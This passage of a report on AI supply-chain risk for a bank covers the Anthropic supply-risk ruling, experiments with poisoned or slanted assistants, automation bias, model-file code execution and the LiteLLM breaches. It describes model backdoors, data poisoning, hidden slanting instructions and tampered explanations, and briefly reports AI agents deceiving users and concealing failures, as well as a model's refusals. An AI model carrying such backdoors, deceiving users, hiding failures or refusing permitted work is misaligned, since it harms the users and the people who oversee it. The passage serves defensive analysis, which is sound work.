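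The majority also accepted that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version once it was in use. But the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

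Although the appeals court and Judge Lin reached opposite results, the court did not dispute her view that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, but Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought it does.

Anthropic argues that the department could have declined to buy a product that did not meet its needs. Its lawyer told the judges that the law required Hegseth to try less intrusive measures first, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It claims in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit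 Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the designation under the 2018 law still stood.

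### A refusal is not a breach

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, attributed the risk to Anthropic's terms of service. "They don't want to do the things that we need them to do," he told CNBC, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This dispute does not involve an intruder or a tampered file.

The department's main worry is therefore availability, meaning whether the model will do the job when someone needs it. This is a reasonable worry for an army, since the supplier's motives make little difference to a soldier whose software refuses an order. But the remedy is a different contract or a different supplier. Looking for altered files, working out which decisions they affected, and restoring clean copies would help after a security breach, but not here.

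The finding that Claude is "subject to manipulation" is closer to a finding about integrity, but it describes Anthropic's power to manipulate the model, and there is no finding that the company misused that power. Every supplier that trains a model and sends updates has the same power, including the bank's vendor. If having this power counted as a compromise, the bank could not buy a model from any of them.

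### Judging the supplier or judging the product

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues for judging AI models by their supplier in a joint report on Chinese models published on 20 November. It compares the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked well, but which later cost billions of dollars to remove. It also finds that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

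The proofs about undetectable backdoors support this point, but they apply equally to an American supplier, so the argument depends on some reason to think this particular supplier would plant one. Suppose the bank puts the chance of a backdoor at 5% for one supplier and 0.5% for another (invented figures). It gives both models a test that catches half of all backdoors and never flags a clean model. If both pass, the chances fall to about 2.6% and 0.25%. The first supplier is still about ten times as suspect, so people who disagreed about the two suppliers before the test will still disagree afterwards.

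A supplier's country also affects what its customers find out when something goes wrong. China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not necessarily to the public, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. It adds that Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws found by one of its models and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. But when Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents, it found agents powered by Chinese models deceiving users and concealing failures much as American ones do, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*.

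But judgements about suppliers are easy to abuse, because an opinion of a company's loyalties is much harder to refute than the result of a product test, which other people can repeat. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials described the Anthropic designation in a court filing as "conclusion first and justification later".

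Bans on Chinese suppliers are hard to apply consistently. The House committee finds that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A bank that refused to deal with Chinese suppliers could still buy a model built on DeepSeek from a vendor in London.

The bank should rely mainly on tests to judge how easily a model can be hijacked, because it can measure this weakness directly, and the maker's nationality then adds little. AgentDojo, an open-source set of hijacking tests that CAISI has used on one of Anthropic's models, includes a simulated bank. The bank should not leave the testing to the supplier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI, using tests it had committed to in advance, estimated the gap at about eight months.

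Tests are much weaker evidence about rare behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden, so the bank has to rely more on its judgement of the supplier and of anyone who can give the supplier orders. How much control the supplier keeps also matters. If the bank downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on its own servers, the file may already contain a backdoor, but DeepSeek cannot later change the bank's copy or refuse to run it, both of which an American company can do with a model it hosts itself.

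## Experiments on whether human users notice corrupted AI advice

If tests cannot rule out that a supplier's model is compromised, the usual safeguard is to have a person approve its output. At the bank, an analyst would review the payment and the model's recommendation before any money moved. This works only if the analyst notices when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people notice by giving them deliberately corrupted AI assistants.

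### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 30 professional developers from three companies. They had ten years' programming experience on average, and twelve worked in cybersecurity. Each had to write code that encrypted social security numbers, looked up students in a database and found the internet address behind a domain name. Ten developers had an assistant that wrote code from a description in English, ten had one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Without telling the participants, the researchers had poisoned the model behind both assistants so that it suggested insecure code for these tasks.

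| Flaw in the finished code | No AI tool | Line completion | Code from a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Database query that a user could hijack | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command that a user could hijack | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Each assistant had 40 chances to pass on a planted flaw, four with each of its ten users. The developers who described what they wanted accepted a flaw 33 times. They typically skimmed the code and concentrated on whether it worked, and insecure code can still work. The line-completion group accepted only 13. Most of them began by searching the web, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted in a complete example, so the lower count was not due to greater suspicion.

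Three of the ten participants who worked from descriptions rejected or repaired any of the planted code. One was a security specialist who fixed the code in two tasks but accepted the insecure key when time ran short. Another doubted that the code would run. The third wrote one program without the assistant because she had found on an earlier task that starting with it kept her from thinking of other solutions.

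The security specialists did no better overall, but with four in each group the study could have missed a real difference. Most of them knew little about secure encryption, and they said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time allowed.

The study had no group with a clean assistant, so it cannot show how much of the insecurity came from the poisoning. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which people using an ordinary AI tool also wrote less secure code than people without one. Reviewers are also unlikely to catch a planted error that they would have made themselves. In the database task, nine of the ten developers without a tool made that mistake unprompted, and the tenth avoided it only by accident.

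### Writers and voters with a slanted model

A slanted argument is harder to recognise than insecure code, which an expert can check against a standard. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

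Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue in favour of social media, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the favourable group said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The two assistants differed only in their slant, so merely having an assistant can't explain the gap between their users.

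Few people noticed the assistant's slant. When it argued for what they already believed, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% when it argued against their views. Haste explains part of the result, since the slant had its largest effect on people who finished in under 160 seconds, but the slant also clearly affected those who took four to six minutes.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had a better comparison group, who talked to a neutral version of the same model, GPT-3.5. In one task, 299 Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the model and then made a final one. On average, Democrats who had talked to a conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and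 gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who had talked to a liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

In this experiment, 54% of the people with a slanted model recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that it influenced them less than those who missed the bias. They caution that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found a similar pattern. Physicians tended to rate a model's biased answers as neutral or poor, yet after reading them their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse. These estimates are very imprecise, but if the pattern held at the bank, an analyst would complain about the vendor's model and still approve what it recommends.

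### Doctors given wrong answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias causes two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls them errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

The strongest experimental evidence on whether people follow wrong AI advice comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion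 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Experience helped here more clearly than it had for the programmers, probably because the senior radiologists were experts in this specific task, whereas Oh's security specialists mostly knew about other parts of security. By the same reasoning, ten years in banking would help an analyst less than ten years of reviewing the kind of payment in question.

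In *Trust or Verify?*, a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), physicians made diagnoses with the help of ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians came from several institutions in Pakistan, had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. One group received some erroneous recommendations and the other received only error-free ones, a comparison the coding study lacked. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower.

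Some studies have found that people do correct AI errors. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the studies that found a bias paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and the survey suggests that these workers had little reason to check the AI's advice. That is a fair objection to the opinion experiments, in which Jakesch and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for about six minutes' work. It does not invalidate the medical results, since radiologists rating mammograms are experts doing something close to their job, although no patient was at risk if they erred.

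The bank's analysts would have more at stake than any of these participants, which should make them more careful. But they would also see the system give good advice on thousands of payments, and in Dratsch's experiment ten correct suggestions were enough to build the radiologists' trust. After those ten, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists had far more chances to become suspicious than an analyst facing one corrupted payment in 100,000. Nobody has run such an experiment over several months, or with payment analysts.

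These studies also used older models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which wrote less convincingly than current systems do. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, though it found no study that had tested this directly.

### Warnings, explanations and deciding first

The physicians in Pakistan already had training in AI, so training alone did not solve the problem. Warnings have had mixed results. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, that built on work by Jakesch and colleagues. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice its bias. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American's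 *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

A more pointed warning did make people harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The model was instructed to talk them out of it truthfully. When the researchers first told people that the model was biased against their own political party, it changed their minds 28% less, and they wrote and argued more. A vaguer notice, which mentioned bias but not its direction, had significantly less effect.

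The two studies may differ because of how the warnings were worded or because of the tasks. Arguing with a chatbot gives people more opportunity to resist than accepting a suggested end to a sentence does. For the bank, the result suggests that a warning on every screen that "the model may make mistakes" will achieve little, while "someone may have altered this model to release payments to certain accounts" might achieve more. But even with the strongest warning, most of the persuasive effect remained. That warning also made people less willing to accept correct advice, so an analyst who read it every day would probably hold more legitimate payments too.

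Explanations give users only limited help in noticing corrupted advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and pictures showing the basis for each recommendation did not prevent this. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. In payment screening, for example, a user can check "Held because the account number differs from last month's invoice" in a minute, but checking "Released because the pattern is consistent with normal trading" takes about as long as screening the payment from scratch. Whoever corrupted the model may also have corrupted the explanation.

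*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely on AI less blindly when they must decide before they see its recommendation. But in an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who decided first still changed their answers about 33% of the time when a biased AI disagreed with them. They had judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then seen the AI's answer and been allowed to change their own.

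If an analyst working alone would stop 80% of fraudulent transfers, but drops a correct objection 33% of the time after seeing the model's "release", she would stop about 54%. These figures are illustrative, since the 33% comes from judging faces. The bank could avoid this loss by recording her first decision and, whenever it differs from the model's, sending the transfer to a second analyst who sees neither answer.

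### Which payments an analyst could catch

In the bank's system, analysts see only the payments that the model passes to them, so even an alert analyst can't catch a fraudster's transfer that a backdoor makes the model release. Even at only one minute each, reviewing 100,000 payments a day would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is worst in rare or ambiguous cases, under time pressure, and when the software makes acceptance the default. A queue of payments with "release" already selected would combine all of these conditions.

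People would catch a corrupted model fairly quickly if it held legitimate payments, because customers would call. They would also notice a general rise in fraud once victims reported it. An analyst can catch an individual error if she has an independent record to check. For example, if someone has removed a name from the vendor's copy of the sanctions list, she will find it in the government's own list, but not by searching the vendor's copy again.

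She is much less likely to catch a transfer between two accomplices that is described as payment for an ordinary invoice. Neither party will complain, so the bank may never learn that the decision was wrong. Having a person approve an assistant's answers also wouldn't protect the bank from hidden tool calls like SilentCall's.

The bank can test how well its analysts catch bad recommendations by slipping known frauds into the queue with a false "release" recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a suitable measure, the rate at which people abandon an initially correct judgement after wrong advice. To use it, the bank would need analysts to record a decision before seeing the recommendation. Regular tests would also make wrong recommendations common enough for analysts to expect them.

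For the largest transfers, the bank can have someone decide independently every time, whatever the model's score. A fraudster who knew this could split £4 million into 400 payments of £10,000. If analysts rechecked a random 1% of the small payments it released, they would have about a 98% chance of checking at least one of the 400. If the payments looked so ordinary that an analyst would recognise a fraudulent one only one time in five, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 55%, and much of the money might have left by then.

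## Counts of AI components in use, and of known flaws among them

The experiments show how a compromised component can affect a decision, but not whether AI gives a bank more components that could be compromised. To find out, researchers have counted the packages, models and settings files in AI projects. Nearly all of these projects are open source, because outsiders cannot see the software a bank or its vendor runs.

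### The size of one AI software stack

Cesarano and Monperrus first listed the jobs that software does in an AI system, such as organising training runs, storing finished models and searching documents. For each job, they had a language model suggest open-source projects. They kept a project only if they could confirm from a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, that somebody used it in production. This left 48 projects, with at least one for every job.

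These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which bring in 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. An operator who chooses one of these projects therefore also takes on, on average, nearly four lines of package code for every line of project code. The real total is larger, because the researchers did not trace the dependencies of dependencies for components in C and C++.

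Cesarano and Monperrus call their selection "representative rather than exhaustive". A language model probably suggests well-known projects more readily than obscure ones. No single company has to run all 48. The bank would run only a few itself, while its vendor and the publisher of the base model would run most of the rest.

These numbers show size, but they can't show how much AI adds without a comparable count for a system that has no AI. Any large payment system needs containers, logs and monitoring. The layer that holds this shared infrastructure accounts for 51 million of the projects' 82.6 million lines (about 62%) and most of the transitive packages. Much of the total would probably remain if the bank went back to its old rule-based program.

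### Studies that come close to a comparison

Nobody seems to have counted the suppliers of two systems that do the same job, one with a learned model and one without. *The Invisible Hand of AI Libraries Shaping Open Source Projects and Communities* (2026) sets out to measure something related, how adopting AI libraries affects the complexity of open-source projects, but a project can become more complex without gaining a supplier.

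*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compares how pre-trained models and ordinary software libraries changed across 4,988 releases of 323 GitHub projects that use such models. Developers typically added models late in a project's life and then kept them, so the models accumulated. Sometimes a developer added a new model just to test one that was already there. This is fairly good evidence that models add to existing dependencies instead of replacing them. But every project in the sample had adopted a model, so the study cannot show how many libraries similar projects without models added over the same years.

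Projects added, removed or replaced a model in only 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third of the rate for libraries. Fewer changes give an attacker fewer chances to slip in a bad replacement, but a bad model that does get in may stay longer. The count covers only changes in a project's own code, so it misses cases where the code downloads a model from the hub without naming an exact version and the publisher later replaces the file.

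*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares flaws in AI and other software, but not their numbers of dependencies. It covers the Python packages behind 52 open-source language models. About three-quarters of the repositories that listed their dependencies included at least one package version with a known vulnerability. Half of the vulnerabilities in these packages went undisclosed for more than 56 months after they first appeared, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

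AI may not be the reason for that gap, since a later study can include flaws that took longer to find. The most common type of flaw allows denial of service, in which an attacker makes a service crash or stall. Such an attack would delay the bank's payments without changing which ones it releases.

AI agents bring a newer kind of dependency. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, reads settings files that contain instructions and list the outside tools it may use. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 such setups on GitHub. In 9.8% of them, the settings named a tool package without specifying an exact version, so the agent can pick up a compromised new release without anyone deciding to install it. The share was 24.5% among setups that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard through which agents connect to these packages.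 Of all the setups, 2.5% gave the agent broad permission to run commands. A rule-based program doesn't have these agent dependencies, although failing to specify an exact version is an old mistake in ordinary software too.

### How opening a model can run a program

Many of the known flaws in published models concern the file that holds the model, not its weights. Python programs often save a model in a format called pickle, which stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Some of these instructions call functions, which the computer runs as it loads the file. These functions normally reassemble arrays of numbers, but a malicious file can call one that runs any command the attacker chooses, before anyone has used the model.

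If the bank's vendor loaded such a file, the attacker's command would run with the vendor's permissions. It could copy passwords or alter the model the vendor was about to ship. Testing the model's answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the downloaded weights may be good. Ordinary software has the same weakness, and people have long opened documents without realizing they contained programs.

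Some formats avoid this by storing only the weights. The user must then get the code that defines the model's structure elsewhere, and that code could be malicious. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined two tools that try to offer both safety and convenience, Keras with its "safe mode" and the Skops library. Both describe the whole model in a text format meant for data, then turn the description back into working code. The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in this process, each of which let a file's author run commands on the user's computer. In one case, Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting when the file was in an older format.

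The developers of both tools fixed the flaws the researchers reported. But users get the fixes only if they update, and 2023 versions of Keras were still being downloaded more often than most newer ones. Google's security team told the researchers that loading untrusted models "is like running untrusted code".

Users seem to take the word "safe" at face value. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them it was about security. When shown Keras code with safe mode off, 44 worried that the model could run unwanted code, compared with only 8 when safe mode was on. The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the exact shares may not hold for developers in general.

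### Flagged models and the code that uses them

Hugging Face scans uploaded models for dangerous files, partly with tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%), mentioned 21,313 times across 5,040 repositories.

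The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is one Hugging Face made for automated tests. The most popular flagged model that people use for real work sorts text by sentiment. It appears in 449 repositories and 82 public applications on Hugging Face.

"Flagged" means that a scanner found something in the file that matches a known danger, though it may be harmless. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two Keras models containing custom code that did nothing, and Hugging Face labelled both "Unsafe". They also uploaded files that exploited the six vulnerabilities, several weeks after details of the flaws had become public. Hugging Face labelled three of these "Unsafe", never labelled one, and labelled two "Safe" because none of the scanners could read the Skops format.

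Few flagged models are likely to be deliberate attacks. According to figures cited by Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models, or about 3.7%. That is three times as many models as Nguyen, Le and Babar listed, perhaps because the larger total also includes weaker suspicions. Researchers who monitored Hugging Face for three months found 91 malicious models. The flagged models outnumber these by hundreds to one, although an exact ratio would be misleading because the periods and methods differ.

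Nguyen, Le and Babar describe their figures as potential exposure. They accept that code can mention a model without anyone loading it, and that loading a flagged model doesn't prove an attack took place. They may also have missed some users, because a text search won't find a model name that a program assembles while it runs.

To get closer to actual use, they examined how code loads 289 of the flagged models. They found 554 places where a program loaded one in a way relevant to its flaw, and judged that in 553 of them nothing in the code prevented the flaw from taking effect. In roughly half of these cases, the loading function offered no protection. In most of the others, the developer had disabled the protection or had not explicitly enabled it. Not enabling it explicitly is dangerous only if the function's default is unsafe, and defaults can change between library versions.

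None of the 289 models had been flagged for a backdoor. Their flaws could let an attacker run commands when a program loads or uses them, and the scanners do not check for data poisoning. The counts therefore give the bank some indication of the risk of a break-in through a model file, but almost none of the risk of hidden behaviour in the weights.

The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included checking a model's provenance or comparing its hash with a known value. Some code tested a condition before loading a model, but only to decide which model to load or whether to download it. The method finds only common patterns, so it would miss checks written by a handful of developers. A company might also check models centrally before its programmers get them. Still, the result suggests that few developers check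 models in the code that loads them. Package managers for ordinary software can warn developers about known bad versions, but Nguyen, Le and Babar report that equivalent tools for models are missing or immature.

Developers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones. The new files are not necessarily dangerous, because fine-tuning normally saves a new file without any malicious instructions that were in the old one, although whoever did the fine-tuning had to load the old file first. Scanners had flagged only 43 of the 419, but some of the others may never have been scanned. A backdoor in the weights, however, can survive fine-tuning, as the poisoning experiments showed.

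### Problems that developers report

Developers' complaints also show which flaws cause trouble. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an earlier paper by Nguyen, Le and Babar with the same title as the white paper from Plexal and GCSCC, draws on discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face. The researchers trained a classifier, which flagged 312,868 posts as being about security. They then read a random sample of these, discarded the 13.3% that were not about security, and sorted the problems and proposed solutions in the remaining 753.

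| Where the problem lay | Problems | Share of problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own software and infrastructure | 945 | 62% | 369 |
| Outside packages, services and tools | 339 | 22% | 289 |
| The model's inputs and outputs | 164 | 11% | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 5% | 6 |

On these figures, 84% of the problems were in software, infrastructure and outside services, where conventional security teams already have experience. This supports the view of the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners that existing supply-chain security largely applies to AI.

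However, the researchers defined security broadly and included accidents that make a system unavailable. Their largest category, with 325 problems, was incompatible files and packages, which mostly cause crashes. Without that category, models and data account for 20% of the problems instead of 16%, so the broad definition has little effect on their share.

A more serious limitation is that people report only the problems they notice. Developers quickly complain when a package won't install because they see an error message, but a well-made backdoor gives them nothing to report. Data integrity problems appeared in only 3.7% of the posts, which could mean that poisoning is rare or that nobody detects it. The solutions are more informative, since developers had seen the problems they were trying to solve. They proposed 289 solutions for 339 problems with outside packages and services, but only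 39 for 241 problems with models and data. Often they worked around the model, for example by rewording its instructions, without fixing the underlying weakness.

The number of security posts also rose steeply, more than doubling on GitHub between 2022 and 2023. The number of AI projects and users grew in those years too, so the increase does not show that the average project became less secure.

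### Many parts from a few sources

AI systems add software components, but many of these systems use the same few packages. In the repositories that Liu and colleagues studied, 60% of the 482 packages appeared in just one repository, while a small core appeared in more than three-quarters of the repositories. The Gini coefficient for package use was 0.63, where 0 means all packages are equally popular and values near 1 mean use is concentrated on a single package. Some of this concentration has little to do with AI, since two of the most popular packages, json and os, come with Python itself. The third, PyTorch's torch, is specific to machine learning.

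Three of the flagged models were the starting point for 182 of the 419 fine-tuned versions. Nguyen, Le and Babar also found that programs built with Keras, TensorFlow and several other frameworks all fetched their models through the same few Hugging Face functions. Hugging Face could warn users of all these frameworks about flagged models by building a warning into those functions, but anyone who tampered with the functions would reach the same users.

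For the bank, the number of separate suppliers matters more than the number of packages. If its old rule-based program had 20 suppliers, each with the illustrative 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise was about 9.5%. The learned model adds five suppliers, from the data broker to the maker of the accelerators, which raises that chance to 11.8%. If those five were easier or more tempting targets, with a 2% chance each, the chance of at least one compromise would be 18.2%, so they could matter more than thousands of packages from suppliers the bank already relied on.

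The increase is smaller if the new suppliers share infrastructure with the old ones. If the data broker rents servers from the cloud company that ran the bank's old program, the 9.5% already included part of the broker's risk. This reduction is harder to apply to the hub and the publisher of the base model, because the old program needed neither.

The bank is better placed than any researcher to measure the increase, because it has the contracts and software records for both systems and could list who was able to alter each one. It would have to ask its vendor about the parts the vendor obtained from others.

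## Breaches of AI software suppliers and model hubs

Component counts identify possible entry points for an attacker, and incident reports record actual break-ins and what the attackers took. Two of the best-documented cases of 2026 happened to the supplier of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets a program send requests to language models from many providers through one interface. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports more than 95 million downloads a month. At the bank, LiteLLM might sit between the analysts' assistant and the models it uses.

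### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, a popular program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. According to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026), a group called TeamPCP used an access token (a password for programs) stolen three weeks earlier through a badly configured workflow in Trivy's code repository. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to access left over from the earlier incident, which Aqua had not fully cleaned up. BoostSecurity suspects in *20 Days Later* (2026) that nobody had replaced the stolen token.

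On 19 March the attackers used this access to put password-stealing malware into official Trivy releases. Aqua Security (2026) removed the malicious files that evening and published safe versions the next day, but by then Trivy had run inside many other companies' systems.

LiteLLM was one of those companies. Its developers ran the Trivy scanner in their release pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes their software. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, identify three weaknesses in this pipeline. It did not specify an exact version of Trivy, so it could fetch the corrupted one. All its steps shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored there permanently, so the scanner could read them all even though it needed none of them.

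On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware was in the file that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and also ran the malware every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

That addition led to the attack's discovery. Integrity360 (2026) reports that the malware accidentally kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then found the cause. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that someone using the LiteLLM author's account closed the public warning on GitHub, the site that hosts LiteLLM's code, as "not planned", and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

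Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes, while Integrity360 reports almost three hours between the first upload and PyPI's quarantine at 13:38. FutureSearch made the first report to PyPI, so if Integrity360 is right that FutureSearch discovered the problem at 11:48, 40 minutes is too short. LiteLLM gets 95 million downloads a month, or about 2,200 a minute. That is roughly 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 390,000 in three hours, though many of those would have been older, clean versions.

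### Why a gateway holds so many keys

The malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, servers and databases. According to SOCRadar, it also took API keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. An API key identifies a paying customer to a model provider, so a thief can use it to run the models at the customer's expense. A gateway needs a key for every provider it connects to. Anyone who breaks into the gateway's server gets all of them, as Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* explains. LiteLLM (2026) also promotes its product as a single control point for agents and their tools, a use that adds more credentials.

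*LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed 153 gigabytes of stolen data in August and linked them to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. SOCRadar reports that the attackers had already been collecting credentials for five days when they uploaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM, so some of the data may have come from Trivy's users instead of LiteLLM's. The presence of a company's domain in the data also doesn't prove that anyone used its credentials to break in, though SOCRadar found the data for sale on Telegram.

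Some victims probably didn't know they used LiteLLM, because it is a transitive dependency of several frameworks for building AI agents. A developer who installed one of these frameworks that day could have received the malicious version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image specifies an exact version of every package.

LiteLLM's use in AI systems made it worth attacking, but AI had little to do with how the attack worked. Kiran Raj of Endor Labs, quoted by ITPro, thinks the attackers deliberately chose tools that run close to valuable credentials. Trivy fits that description equally well, though it is not an AI product.

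The malware's position in the gateway mattered more to the bank than the keys it stole. Every request and answer passes through the gateway, and the attackers controlled the file that handles them. They also installed a program that could fetch further code. They could have changed the answers an analyst saw, much as Arif and colleagues' altered wrapper did. No published account mentions altered answers, and the attackers seem to have wanted only credentials.

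### A second compromise, with valid signatures

Three days after corrupting LiteLLM's package, the same attackers corrupted one from Telnyx, a communications company. After March, both adopted Trusted Publishers, according to PyPI (2026). This lets PyPI accept releases from a project's own pipeline without a permanent password that somebody could steal. LiteLLM also began signing its container images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in its office, to publish releases, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

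These measures would probably have stopped the March attack, but they did not stop the next one. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence, based on the company's investigation:

- On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to LiteLLM's platform for running AI agents was accidentally made public by the company's own staff. They soon noticed and removed the file, and decided which keys to revoke, but never revoked the master key.
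- On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that let agents propose changes to code. It belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full permissions. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens.
- In the week of 21 October, the company relaxed its approval rule so that it could release fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release.
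- On 21 October, the attacker pointed the pipeline at a copy of the code in an account called Berri-AI, one hyphen away from the real BerriAI. The attacker then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. That version was available on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. Besides the usual cloud credentials, the malware searched for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor, and for the provider keys and model settings in the gateway's database.

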